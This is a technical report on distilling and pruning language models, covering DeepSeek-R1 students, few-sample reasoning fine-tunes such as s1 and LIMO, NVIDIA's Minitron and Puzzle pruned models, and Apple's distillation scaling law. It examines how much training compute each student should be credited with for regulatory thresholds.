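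| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no teacher | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the 800,000 samples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Both models began with identical parameters, so neither size nor pre-training can explain the 25.6-point difference on AIME. After pre-training, one model was trained on reasoning written by a much larger model, while the other learned from its own attempts. The difference in their scores is the best evidence in the R1 papers that the teacher contributed something the base model could not easily learn alone.

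The comparison does not show what that contribution was, because DeepSeek changed several things at once. The distilled student received general samples and a tidy style of reasoning as well as correct solutions. The other model started reinforcement learning with no worked examples, although DeepSeek gave R1 several thousand before that stage. To isolate the effect of the teacher's superior ability, DeepSeek would have needed a third model, fine-tuned on correct answers from people or from a model of its own size. DeepSeek reports that models distilled from a strong teacher's outputs consistently beat models trained directly on human-written data, but its score tables include no version of Qwen2.5-32B trained on such data. DeepSeek also did not match the two runs for compute, and its cost table omits the reinforcement-learning run.

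The 47.0% is also specific to one training recipe. *Beyond Scaling Law* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lists Alibaba's later QwQ-32B, a reasoning model of the same size, at 76.3% on AIME 2024, so a 32-billion-parameter model can do much better than DeepSeek's run suggested.

The evidence for smaller models is mixed. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on a 7B model and a 16B mixture-of-experts model, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves. Another run on Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-following version of that model. DeepSeek's distilled 7B student scored 55.5%, but it was built on a newer base model, so the difference between 22.3% and 55.5% overstates the teacher's effect.

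### How few samples are enough

Others had tried this before DeepSeek, and a large improvement turned out to require far fewer than 800,000 samples. In November 2024, Huang, Zou and colleagues reported in *O1 Replication Journey* that they had fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-72B on tens of thousands of long solutions obtained from OpenAI's o1. The fine-tuned model solved 13 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, compared with 12 for o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini. A one-problem lead over o1-preview means little, and the comparison omits the base model's score, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The experiment did show that a customer could collect useful training material from a closed model, although OpenAI hides o1's raw reasoning and Huang and colleagues had to prompt carefully to get the solutions.

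Two months later, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of training examples to 1,000 in *s1*. They gathered 59,029 questions and had a Google Gemini reasoning model write a solution to each. They then removed the questions that either of two Qwen models could answer, and picked 1,000 of the rest from 50 fields, favoring long solutions. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips and raised its AIME score from 26.7% to 50.0%.

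They raised it further, to 56.7%, by using more compute on each answer. Whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, their software blocked the stop marker and added "Wait", which often led the model to recheck its work. This doesn't change the student's parameters, so the 50.0% is the fairer measure of the training samples' effect.

The choice of samples mattered more than their number. A model trained on all 59,000 solutions scored 53.3%, one problem better than the model trained on the selected 1,000. A model trained on 1,000 solutions chosen at random scored only 36.7%. Muennighoff and colleagues scored one answer per problem, so each problem is worth 3.3 points, and only the difference between the selected and random samples is large enough to take seriously.

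Ye, Huang and colleagues (*LIMO*, February 2025) trained the same starting model on 817 samples and raised its score in their tests from 16.5% to 57.1%. Another of their runs used 114,000 samples written by R1 and reached only 50.2%. They picked the 817 problems from tens of millions, keeping only those that R1 and other strong reasoning models, including DeepSeek's 32B student, often failed to solve. The solutions came from people and from several models, including R1, and the researchers chose the clearest and most thorough.

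"Only 817 samples" therefore describes the last training run but not the work of selecting those samples. Strong models had to attempt a great many problems before the researchers knew which ones to keep, and most of that output was never used to train the student. A distillation step that uses very little compute can follow a generation step that uses much more.

### Do the samples add ability or draw it out?

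Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the base model had already learned to reason from the trillions of tokens in its pre-training, and that fine-tuning "just activates" this ability. The original s1 paper offered this as a hypothesis, while *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which presents the same experiment, treats it as a finding. Ye and colleagues propose much the same explanation, in which a model with enough knowledge from pre-training and enough room to reason at length needs only a few good examples to show it how to use what it knows.

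The dataset's small size alone makes the idea plausible. Ye and colleagues capped each sample at 16,384 tokens, so their 817 samples contain at most about 13 million tokens, less than a millionth of the 18 trillion in Qwen2.5's pre-training corpus. So little text cannot teach a model much mathematics, but it can teach a model to work slowly, check intermediate results and start again after a mistake.

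In a more direct test, Ye and colleagues used their 817 samples to fine-tune a weaker base, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model with the same architecture and number of parameters as the Qwen2.5 model. It scored 10.0% on AIME, against 57.1% for the newer model, and 60.4% on MATH-500, against 94.8%. Both models were fine-tuned on the same samples, so the difference must come from the starting models. Ye and colleagues point to better mathematical and programming data in Qwen2.5, but Alibaba changed more than one thing between the two generations, so the test cannot show which improvement was responsible.

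Wu and colleagues ran a similar comparison with two modern models. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Microsoft's smaller phi-4 had nearly equal AIME scores, 17.5% and 17.9%. After training on 1,000 solutions by R1, Qwen scored 57.1% and phi-4 scored 42.9%. With QwQ-32B as the teacher, they scored 67.5% and 50.6%. The earlier scores didn't predict this difference, so a capability test on a base model can badly underestimate what the model will do after a few hours of fine-tuning.

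The content of the samples also matters less than one might expect. Muennighoff and colleagues kept wrong solutions in their data, and their automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the 1,000 long solutions as correct. Training on these still helped far more than training on 100,000 ordinary worked solutions without long reasoning. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen model on the larger set, its AIME score fell from 16.5% to 6.5%. Even 500 easy problems with solutions by R1 produced a model that scored about 35%.

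This evidence supports the view that the samples mostly draw out what the base already holds. One objection is that the base may have picked up the habit of long reasoning from a teacher earlier, through web pages containing AI-written answers. DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI announced o1. That model can hardly have learned from the output of reasoning models, yet the training taught it to solve about three times as many AIME problems as its instruction-following version could. It may still have seen text from ordinary chat models, so this result answers only part of the objection.

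However, if fine-tuning only switched on a finished ability, samples beyond the first thousand would add nothing. In tests by Wu and colleagues, training on 1,000 R1 solutions raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score on AIME 2024 from 17.5% to 57.1%. DeepSeek's 32B student, trained on 800,000 samples, scored 65.6% in the same tests, seven points below DeepSeek's own figure. The 1,000 solutions therefore closed about four fifths of the gap, though the comparison is approximate because DeepSeek started from the version without instruction training. The remaining fifth could be new skill or simply more practice in using the old one.

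Changing the teacher made a larger difference than adding samples. Trained on 1,000 solutions by QwQ-32B, the same model reached 67.5%, slightly more than DeepSeek's student reached with 800 times as many samples. QwQ-32B is much smaller than R1 and scores slightly lower on AIME. Wu and colleagues also tried Qwen3-235B-A22B, which outscored both R1 and QwQ-32B on AIME, and found it no better than QwQ-32B as a teacher for mathematics. They recommend choosing a teacher by a short trial run instead of its benchmark scores.

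The results for phi-4 suggest that longer answers don't explain QwQ-32B's success as a teacher, although its students often write more. Phi-4's answers averaged about 12,300 tokens after training on R1's solutions and 12,400 after training on QwQ-32B's, yet the second version scored nearly eight points higher.

The teacher's size is therefore a poor guide to how good a student will be. If most of the student's ability comes from the base model, most of the compute behind that ability is already in the student-only total, which includes the base's pre-training. The teacher supplies a way of using that ability, and DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning run shows that a base model may struggle to find one without a teacher. Almost all of these experiments are about mathematics, where a grader can check answers and Qwen's pre-training was strong. They are much weaker evidence that a thousand samples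 would draw out an ability in a field where the base had seen little.

### Later students and their distance from the frontier

The most striking result with few samples came from NTele-R1-32B, which Wu and colleagues trained in August 2025. They started from DeepSeek's 32B student, which had already learned from 800,000 samples. They had QwQ-32B answer the 1,000 questions in the s1 dataset, removed wrong solutions, and kept 237 problems that the student found difficult. They then gathered several contrasting solutions to each problem, for 965 samples in all.

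Training on these raised the student's score from 65.6% to 81.9% on AIME 2024 and from 53.5% to 77.3% on AIME 2025. The plain set of 1,000 answers had already raised the two scores to 79.6% and 73.2%, so most of the improvement came from the new teacher. The same method with programming problems raised the student's score on hard LiveCodeBench tasks from 10.4% to 28.4%.

NTele-R1 scored higher than both of its teachers in Wu and colleagues' tables. On the two AIME exams, R1 scored 79.2% and 70.0%, and QwQ-32B scored 76.3% and 67.3%. This counts against Huang and colleagues' warning that a teacher's capabilities set a ceiling for its students. NTele-R1 may have surpassed its teachers because it learned from two models and saw only solutions that had passed a check, so its examples were better than its teachers' average answer.

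The table compares students with a leading model from around the time of their release. Each group ran its own tests, so differences of a few points between rows mean little.

| Student | Release | Parameters | Teacher | Samples | AIME 2024 (%) | Leading model at the time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues' model | Nov. 2024 | 72 billion | o1 | Tens of thousands | 43.3 | o1-mini, 70.0 |
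| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Jan. 2025 | 32 billion | Early R1 and V3 | 804,745 | 72.6 | R1, 79.8 |
| s1-32B | Jan. 2025 | 32 billion | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 50.0 | R1, 79.8 |
| LIMO | Feb. 2025 | 32 billion | R1, other models and people | 817 | 57.1 | R1, 79.8 |
| NTele-R1-32B | Aug. 2025 | 32 billion | QwQ-32B, after early R1 and V3 | 965, after 804,745 | 81.9 | Qwen3-235B-A22B, 85.7 |

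The students trained on only about a thousand samples scored more than 20 points below R1, a long way from the frontier even in early 2025. NTele-R1 came within four points of Qwen3-235B-A22B, but Wu and colleagues compared it only with open models, so their results don't show how far it was from the leading closed models.

Later developers have increasingly mixed imitation with other kinds of training. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes open reasoning models that combine a teacher's written solutions with reinforcement learning, adjustable reasoning budgets or parameters merged from several models. Two such models can differ in all these ways at once, and their scores also depend on the prompt and on how many tokens they may use. In 2025 Microsoft released Phi-4-reasoning, which learned from selected written solutions, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus,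 which added reinforcement learning. Comparing the two can indicate what the reinforcement learning contributed. When a developer publishes only the final model, readers cannot tell from its score how much came from the teacher.

AIME 2024 is also becoming less useful for measuring the distance to the frontier. The best open model in Wu and colleagues' comparison solved about 86% of it, so no other model can score more than about 14 points higher. DeepSeek's 32B student was twice as far behind o1 on GPQA Diamond as on AIME, which shows that a model can be close to the frontier on a math competition and much further behind on another test.

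## Students cut down from a larger model: Minitron

NVIDIA makes the student out of the teacher, whereas DeepSeek started with base models that other companies had trained and used the teacher only in the last step. NVIDIA deletes parts of a trained model, which is called pruning, and then trains what is left to match the output probabilities of the original, or parent. It calls both this method and the first models made with it Minitron. Retraining takes roughly ten times as many tokens as DeepSeek's fine-tuning did, but still a small fraction of what pre-training takes. The compute that went into such a student is harder to determine, because the student starts with weights that the parent's training produced.

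### From parent to student

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Between layers, the token is a list of numbers, and each position in the list is called a channel. Inside a layer, several attention heads draw on earlier tokens in parallel, and a block of units called neurons transforms the result. Depth pruning deletes whole layers, while width pruning keeps the layers but makes them narrower by deleting channels, neurons or heads.

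Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, explain how they cut NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 15B down to about 8 billion parameters:

1. They ran 1,024 text samples through the parent and scored every head, neuron and channel by the size of its output. They scored a layer by how much the model's predictions suffered without it, or by how much it changed its input.
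2. They listed the combinations of sizes that would give about 8 billion parameters, 15 in all. For each one they deleted the lowest-scoring parts of the parent.
3. They retrained all 15 candidates on 1.8 billion tokens each and picked the best.
4. They retrained that candidate on 94 billion tokens, with the parent as its teacher.

The resulting model, Minitron 8B, has all of the parent's 32 layers and 48 heads, but only two thirds of its channels and neurons.

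The score of a neuron combines its outputs in two stages. If a(b, t) is the neuron's output on token t of sample b, the score is

√( Σ_b ( average over t of |a(b, t)| )² )

Squaring the averages protects neurons that matter only for some kinds of text. With four samples, a neuron that averages 1 on each scores 2, while a neuron that averages 3 on one and 0 on the others scores 3, even though its overall average is lower. Scoring takes negligible compute because it needs only forward passes over a small amount of text.

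Pruning alone leaves the model almost useless. *Small LLMs* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), an independent test by researchers mostly at Princeton and New York University, used Minitron's width method to remove about half of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The model's average on eight multiple-choice tests fell from 74.0% to 37.9%, close to the roughly 34% expected from guessing. Retraining on 50 billion tokens brought the average back to about 70%.

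Muralidharan and colleagues retrained the students using only the loss on output probabilities, because the parent's probabilities worked better without the ordinary next-token loss. The parent also has to process every token, at 2 FLOP per parameter. Running the 15B parent therefore adds about 60% to the compute of retraining an 8B student, and takes more compute than training a 4B student.

### The 2024 models

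Muralidharan and colleagues pruned the 8B student further, to about 4 billion parameters. Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) then applied the method to two models from other companies, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo 12B, in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*. The table gives NVIDIA's own test results for all of them. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, GSM8K has school math problems, ARC-Challenge has school science questions, and MBPP has short programming tasks.

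| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) | MBPP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 15B (parent) | 15.6 billion | 8 trillion | 66.6 | 48.5 | 58.8 | 38.0 |
| Minitron 8B | 8.3 billion | 94 billion | 63.8 | 51.3 | 52.6 | 35.2 |
| Minitron 4B | 4.2 billion | 94 billion | 58.6 | 24.1 | 50.9 | 28.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (parent) | 8.0 billion | 15 trillion | 65.3 | 48.6 | 57.9 | 42.3 |
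| Llama-3.1-Minitron 4B, width | 4.5 billion | 94 billion | 60.5 | 41.2 | 55.6 | 32.4 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B (parent) | 12.2 billion | Not given | 69.0 | 56.4 | 65.1 | 42.6 |
| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 8B | 8.4 billion | 380 billion | 69.5 | 58.5 | 64.4 | 43.8 |
| Mistral 7B, for comparison | 7.3 billion | 8 trillion | 64.1 | 37.0 | 60.3 | 38.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, for comparison | 8.0 billion | Over 15 trillion | 65.3 | 50.3 | 57.8 | 42.4 |

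The students' token counts cover only the retraining. Muralidharan and colleagues describe Minitron 8B as on a par with Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. That is fair for MMLU and GSM8K but too generous for the other two tests, where Minitron 8B is four to eight points behind. The 4B model was pruned more heavily, and its losses were uneven. It scored 8 points below the parent on MMLU and half as high as the parent on GSM8K.

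The choice of what to delete also matters. Sreenivas and colleagues made a second Llama student of the same size by removing 16 of the 32 layers. It scored within two points of the width-pruned version on MMLU but only 16.8% on GSM8K, compared with 41.2% for the width-pruned version.

NVIDIA had no access to the original training data for other companies' models, and a teacher gives poorer guidance on text unlike its training data. Sreenivas and colleagues therefore first trained each teacher on about 100 billion tokens of NVIDIA's own data, a step they call teacher correction. Correcting the Llama teacher took about 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP, nearly twice the 2.5 × 10^21 used to retrain the student. The paper's claim of 150 times fewer training tokens leaves out both this correction and the compute used to run the teacher.

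The same omission affects the Mistral student. Sreenivas and colleagues compare its 380 billion training tokens with the 15 trillion used for Llama 3.1 8B, a 40-fold difference. Retraining the student took about 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP, running the teacher took about 0.9 × 10^22, and correcting the teacher took about 0.7 × 10^22. The total is about a twentieth of the compute Meta used to train Llama 3.1 8B, not counting what Mistral used to train the parent.

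That student slightly outscored its parent on three of the four tests. NVIDIA's data may explain some of this, although training the parent on 100 billion tokens of the same data did not raise its GSM8K score.

None of the three parents was a frontier model, even in 2024. They score between 65 and 69% on MMLU, while NVIDIA's later report *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) gives 88.6% for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released the same summer as the 8B version. The 2024 results show that a small model can perform almost as well as a mid-sized one after retraining with little compute, but not whether the same would work with a frontier parent.

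### Forty times fewer tokens, 1.8 times less compute

NVIDIA's 40-times figure compares the training tokens needed for each additional model. The company's previous 8B model, Nemotron-3 8B, trained on 3.8 trillion tokens, about 40 times Minitron 8B's 94 billion. The figure doesn't count the tokens used to train the 15B parent, which Minitron 8B requires.

Muralidharan and colleagues work out the saving for a family of three models with 15, 8 and 4 billion parameters. One training step takes 4.4 × 10^17 FLOP for the largest, 2.5 × 10^17 for the middle one and 1.2 × 10^17 for the smallest. They assume that all three would otherwise train for the same number of steps. In units of 10^17 FLOP per step, training the whole family from scratch takes

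4.4 + 2.5 + 1.2 = 8.1

and training only the largest, then pruning it, takes

4.4 + 2.5/40 + 1.2/40 ≈ 4.5.

So the family needs 1.8 times less compute. The parent accounts for 98% of what remains, so even if the students took no compute, the saving would rise only to 8.1/4.4, or 1.84 times. The calculation ignores the compute used to run the parent as a teacher, but including it lowers the saving only from 1.80 to 1.77 times.

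A developer who wants only the 8B model and has no parent yet would use less compute by training it from scratch, which takes 2.5 units, than by training and pruning a parent, which takes about 4.5. Pruning saves compute only when someone needs the parent anyway or has already trained it.

The saving reported later in *Nemotron Elastic* (2025) looks much larger for the same reason. NVIDIA derives a 9B and a 6B model from a 12B parent in a single run of 110 billion tokens, and reports that this takes over 360 times less training than building a family from scratch. The comparison apparently leaves out the parent's own training on 20 trillion tokens, because training two more models on 20 trillion tokens each would take 40 trillion, which is 364 times 110 billion. With the parent included on both sides, the saving in compute is about 2.2 times.

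### Pruned students against small models trained from scratch

The family calculation assumes that a pruned student is as good as a model of the same size trained from scratch. Muralidharan and colleagues tested this with several 4B models. The one trained from scratch scored 24.4% on MMLU after 150 billion tokens and 26.2% after 400 billion, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. A model pruned from the 15B parent and retrained on ordinary text for 150 billion tokens did no better. When the pruned model learned from the parent's probabilities instead, it reached 37.8% after 100 billion tokens. Pruning in two stages, first to 8B and then to 4B, raised the score to 42.5%.

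The Minitron paper treats 150 billion tokens of ordinary training as equal in compute to 100 billion tokens of distillation, since distillation also has to run the teacher. By the standard formula, the ordinary runs took about 3.8 × 10^21 FLOP and the distilled run from the 15B parent took about 5.6 × 10^21. This difference does not explain the poor MMLU score of the model that started from random weights, which was still at chance after 400 billion tokens and 1.0 × 10^22 FLOP. But MMLU is a poor test for models with so little training, because models score near chance on it until they have learned a good deal. The gap was much smaller on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely continuation of a passage. The 400-billion-token model scored 48.2% and the distilled one 51.0%.

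In June 2026, Xu and colleagues published a cleaner comparison. They trained their own 8-billion-parameter model with the Llama 3.1 architecture on 200 billion tokens, pruned it to 4.5 billion parameters and retrained it on another 50 billion tokens. They also trained models with the pruned architecture from random weights, on either the same 50 billion tokens or all 250 billion. Finally, they pruned Meta's released Llama 3.1 8B. The results below are for Minitron's width pruning, and the FLOP figures are calculated from the published parameter and token counts.

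| 4.5B model | Training the parent (FLOP) | Training the 4.5B model (FLOP) | Average on eight tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, 50 billion tokens | None | 1.4 × 10^21 | 59.9 |
| From scratch, 250 billion tokens | None | 6.8 × 10^21 | 67.5 |
| From scratch, 500 billion tokens | None | 1.35 × 10^22 | 68.5 |
| Pruned from their own 8B, 50 billion tokens | 9.6 × 10^21 | 1.4 × 10^21 | 66.3 |
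| Pruned from Meta's 8B, 50 billion tokens | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^21 | 70.1 |

With the same 50 billion tokens, the pruned student beats the model trained from scratch by 6.4 points. When the model trained from scratch gets all 250 billion tokens, it beats the student by 1.2 points. That run also used less compute, 6.8 × 10^21 FLOP compared with 1.1 × 10^22 for the whole pruning pipeline, because most of the pipeline's tokens passed through the larger parent. With equal compute, the model trained from scratch could have processed about 400 billion tokens and would probably have led by a little more.

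Depth pruning finished 1.8 points behind training from scratch in the same comparison. Wanda and SparseGPT, which set individual weights to zero instead of removing whole channels, finished 0.9 and 1.2 points ahead in their most flexible versions. Xu and colleagues conclude that only fine-grained pruning passes on something that extra tokens cannot replace. Their table doesn't fully support this, since FLAP, which removes whole channels and heads, finished 1.4 points ahead. An appendix describes some of the sparse methods as slightly behind, but the averages in the main table have them ahead by the same margins, so the appendix seems to have the sign reversed.

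These differences are close to the noise. Xu and colleagues trained each model only once, and the errors they give for each test imply an uncertainty of about 0.4 points in the average over all eight. The averages for the same models also differ by up to a point between the main results and the appendix, which is the source of the 500-billion-token and Meta rows. The results suggest that longer training roughly cancels the advantage of pruning, but they are too close to show which method is better.

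Xu and colleagues also left out distillation, which is half of the Minitron method. They retrained with ordinary next-token prediction, without the parent's logits, and acknowledge that distillation might narrow or close the gap. The NVIDIA test suggests that the effect depends on the benchmark. Training on the parent's probabilities added 13 points on MMLU but only 0.2 on HellaSwag, though with a third fewer tokens. The eight tests that Xu and colleagues used include HellaSwag but not MMLU.

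The last row of the table matters most to a regulator. The student cut from Meta's model outscored a model trained from scratch with ten times the compute used to retrain the student. The parent's training had used more than 500 times as much compute as the retraining, and some of the benefit evidently carried over in the weights. Meta's training data may also have been better, so the parent's extra compute may not explain the whole lead.

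### Is the parent's training the student's own?

For DeepSeek's 32B student, the base model came from Alibaba and the teacher from DeepSeek, so their pre-training runs were counted separately. For a pruned student, the parent model is both the base and the teacher. Student-only compute includes the base's pre-training, so it already includes all of the parent's training. Whole-chain compute then adds only the compute for running the teacher and for any teacher correction, because adding the parent's training again would count it twice.

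The training compute attributed to Minitron 8B depends heavily on whether its parent's is included. Retraining Minitron 8B took 4.7 × 10^21 FLOP, while training the parent took 7.5 × 10^23, about 160 times as much. Only the second figure is above the EU's guideline of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models.

NVIDIA later deleted nearly half of the parent's parameters, so someone could object to counting all of the parent's training compute. Counting only the surviving 8.3 billion parameters over the parent's 8 trillion tokens gives 4.0 × 10^23 FLOP, but this treats those parameters as if they had trained alone. Every update to them depended on the predictions of the full 15-billion-parameter model.

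The best reason to count the parent's training compute is that the student uses the results of that training. In an early experiment, Muralidharan and colleagues retrained a width-pruned 8B model on 1.8 billion tokens, and it reached a loss of 2.05 on new text. An 8B model trained from random weights on the same number of tokens had a loss of 3.95. Nobody would count only the fine-tuning compute for a fine-tuned Llama, and a pruned model is also an existing model that was trained further, after some of its parts were removed.

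This reasoning weakens as the pruning gets harsher. When Xu and colleagues cut 30 of the 32 layers from their 8B model, the student averaged 48.1% after retraining, and the same architecture trained from random weights averaged 48.3%. The parent's compute no longer made any measurable difference. Width pruning to the same size kept a 5-point lead. How much a student inherits therefore has to be tested case by case, most directly by training the same architecture from scratch on the retraining tokens.

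The exemption that Casper and colleagues propose for free open models gives odd results for these students. Under that rule, Minitron 8B's total includes the full 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP used to train its parent, because NVIDIA trained that model itself. The Llama student's total is only about 9 × 10^21 FLOP, including teacher correction, because Meta trained its parent. Yet NVIDIA used the same method for both students, and the two parents took almost the same compute to train.

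If the parent's training is included, pruned students do not show more capability than their compute would predict. Counted this way, the Llama student took about as much compute as a 4.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 27 trillion tokens, and it scores lower than its parent. It looks like an exception to the scaling laws only when the parent's training is left out.

### NVIDIA's pruned models in 2025 and 2026

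NVIDIA has since pruned much larger models, partly with a related method introduced in *Puzzle* (2024). For each layer, Puzzle trains several replacements that take less compute to run, such as a narrower version or one without attention. An optimization program then picks one replacement per layer to meet a speed or memory target, so the layers can differ in size.

| Student | Year | Parent | Tokens in the main retraining | Retraining the student (FLOP) |
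|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron Super 49B | 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 40 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra 253B | 2025 | Llama 3.1 405B | 153 billion | 2.3 × 10^23 |
| Nemotron Nano 2 9B | 2025 | NVIDIA's own 12B | About 136 billion | About 8 × 10^21 |
| Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle 75B (9.3B active) | 2026 | Nemotron 3 Super 121B (12.8B active) | 120 to 320 billion | 0.7–1.8 × 10^22 |
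| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B (9B active) | 2026 | Nemotron 3.5 Super 120B (12B active) | 120 billion | 6.5 × 10^21 |

Ultra is the clearest example of a pruned model near the frontier. In April 2025, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis rated it the most intelligent open model. If Meta trained the 405B parent on 15 trillion tokens, as it did its 8B model, the parent took about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU's 10^25 threshold. Retraining Ultra took less than a hundredth of the parent's compute, so Ultra exceeds the threshold only if its developer has to count Meta's training run.

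Ultra's ranking is weaker evidence about pruning itself. After retraining, the pruned model nearly matched its parent on MMLU (88.1% against 88.6%) and beat it on the MATH-500 math problems (80.4% against 69.6%). But 88 billion of the 153 billion tokens used in retraining were for ordinary continued pre-training. NVIDIA then fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 and added reinforcement learning. *Llama-Nemotron* attributes much of the model's performance on hard science questions to the reinforcement learning.

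With Nano 2, NVIDIA applied Minitron to a model it had already trained to reason. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), the student beat Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and was comparable to its 12B parent on most tests. The parent's pre-training took about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and the distillation added less than 1% to that. NVIDIA removed only six of 62 layers because accuracy dropped quickly when it removed more. In short trial runs, a version with 56 layers averaged 51.5% on reasoning tests and one with 52 layers averaged 44.9%.

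Newer methods produce several students at once. *Star Elastic* (2026) uses one run of 160 billion tokens to produce models with 23 and 12 billion parameters whose weights are subsets of a 30-billion-parameter parent's. All three models share one training history, so how much compute to assign to each is largely a matter of convention.

The two large students of 2026 are mixture-of-experts models, and pruning them means removing or narrowing experts, or using fewer of them for each token. In *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B*, Bercovich, Abramovich and colleagues (2026) pruned and retrained the model in three rounds. They found that software engineering suffered most and used reinforcement learning to restore it. In *AutoCompress*, Liang, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2026) let the layers differ in size and searched for the best design within measured limits on speed and memory. Their students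 beat a version of Minitron adapted to the same limits by 0.6 to 6.6 points, depending on the hardware, so pruning can preserve more than the 2024 method did.

Bolt has the most complete public figures for compute used and accuracy lost. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), the pruning and distillation took about 64 hours on 128 chips, and the student averaged 54.7 on nine benchmarks, 95% of its parent's 57.6. Those results are for an intermediate version, which NVIDIA then trained further and compressed, storing most of the weights at about 2 bits each. NVIDIA expects the compression to lower accuracy. The further training included text generated by Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, two models from other companies, so Bolt's whole-chain compute would have to include the compute for those models.

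## How much compute distillation saves once the teacher is counted

A student that starts from random weights and learns only from a teacher's output probabilities is easier to measure than a pruned one. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple trained many such students for *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) and fitted a formula that predicts how good each one will be. Google, NVIDIA and Apple had earlier found that a teacher improves the pre-training of small models, while Liu and colleagues (2024) had found that a teacher makes small models worse.

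### The distillation scaling law

The models in the Apple study had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. Some teachers were smaller than their students. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, on text that wasn't used to train the teacher.

Write N for the student's parameters, D for the number of tokens it trains on, and L_T for the teacher's loss on new text. The fitted law is

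student's loss = L_T + g × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

The bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or sees more text, as in an ordinary scaling law. The factor g measures how hard this teacher is to imitate:

g = L_T^(−c₀) × (1 + (L_T / (d₁ × L₀))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

L₀ is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens, and the remaining letters are positive constants fitted to the experiments. The law's predictions are within about 1% of the measured losses, including for models stronger than those used to fit it.

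The formula leaves out the teacher's size and training data. To check that this was justified, Busbridge and colleagues kept the student fixed and varied how they split a teacher's compute budget between parameters and tokens. The student's result depended only on the loss the teacher reached. A small teacher trained for a long time is as useful as a large one trained briefly if their losses are equal, so a teacher's training compute is only an indirect guide to how well its students will perform.

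### Why a better teacher can make a worse student

When the teacher improves, L_T falls but g rises. At first the better target helps the student more than the added difficulty hurts it. Past some point the difficulty outweighs the benefit and the student gets worse, which researchers call the capacity gap. The turning point depends on how the teacher's loss compares with L₀, so a stronger student can make use of a stronger teacher.

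Busbridge and colleagues prove that a better teacher can produce a worse student in a simple kind of regression. A small example shows why. Suppose the right answer is a sum of four patterns, each with weight 1, and the combined size of a model's weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) cannot exceed 1. A teacher that can represent only the first pattern gives it a weight of 1 and has an error of 1.73. A better teacher that can represent all four gives each a weight of 0.5, which lowers its error to 1.00. But a student that can represent only the first pattern copies the teacher's weight for that pattern. Switching to the better teacher lowers the student's weight from the correct 1 to 0.5, because that teacher uses part of its capacity on patterns the student cannot learn, and the student's error rises from 1.73 to 1.80.

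Small neural networks showed the same pattern on an artificial lookup task. The student improved and then got worse as the teacher became wider, and also as a teacher of fixed width trained on more data. The gap therefore depends on how much the teacher has learned, which is only partly determined by its size.

This may help explain why Wu and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B-A22B was no better a math teacher than the much smaller QwQ-32B. However, their student models learned from written answers, a kind of distillation the Apple experiments did not cover.

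### When distillation beats ordinary training

Whether a teacher saves compute depends on what goes into the total. Since these students start from random weights, the total has three parts:

compute = 6 × student parameters × student tokens
+ 2 × teacher parameters × student tokens
+ 6 × teacher parameters × teacher tokens

The first line is the compute for training the student, and the other two are the compute for running and training the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues use a slightly more exact count that includes attention. If the teacher has more than three times as many parameters as the student, running it takes more compute than training the student.

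If the teacher already exists, distillation produces a better student than ordinary training with the same compute, even counting the compute used to run the teacher. Above a certain amount of compute, which is higher for larger students, ordinary training does as well, or better if the teacher is poorly chosen. A teacher helps the student learn faster but does not change what a model of that size can learn, so ordinary training on enough text produces an equally good model.

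If the compute for training the teacher is counted and the teacher is used for only one student, ordinary training gives a lower loss than distillation at every budget except very large ones, where the two methods roughly tie. Busbridge and colleagues say in their preprint that a developer in this position should use ordinary training. In the conference version, they soften this and call ordinary training "generally preferable".

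They also found that when one compute budget has to cover training the teacher, running it and training the student, the best teacher is only slightly larger than the student, because a much larger one takes too much compute to run. DeepSeek-R1 has about five times as many active parameters as DeepSeek's 7B student, and many teachers are even further from this ideal. Developers build these models for other purposes and then reuse them as teachers, which is when distillation saves compute.

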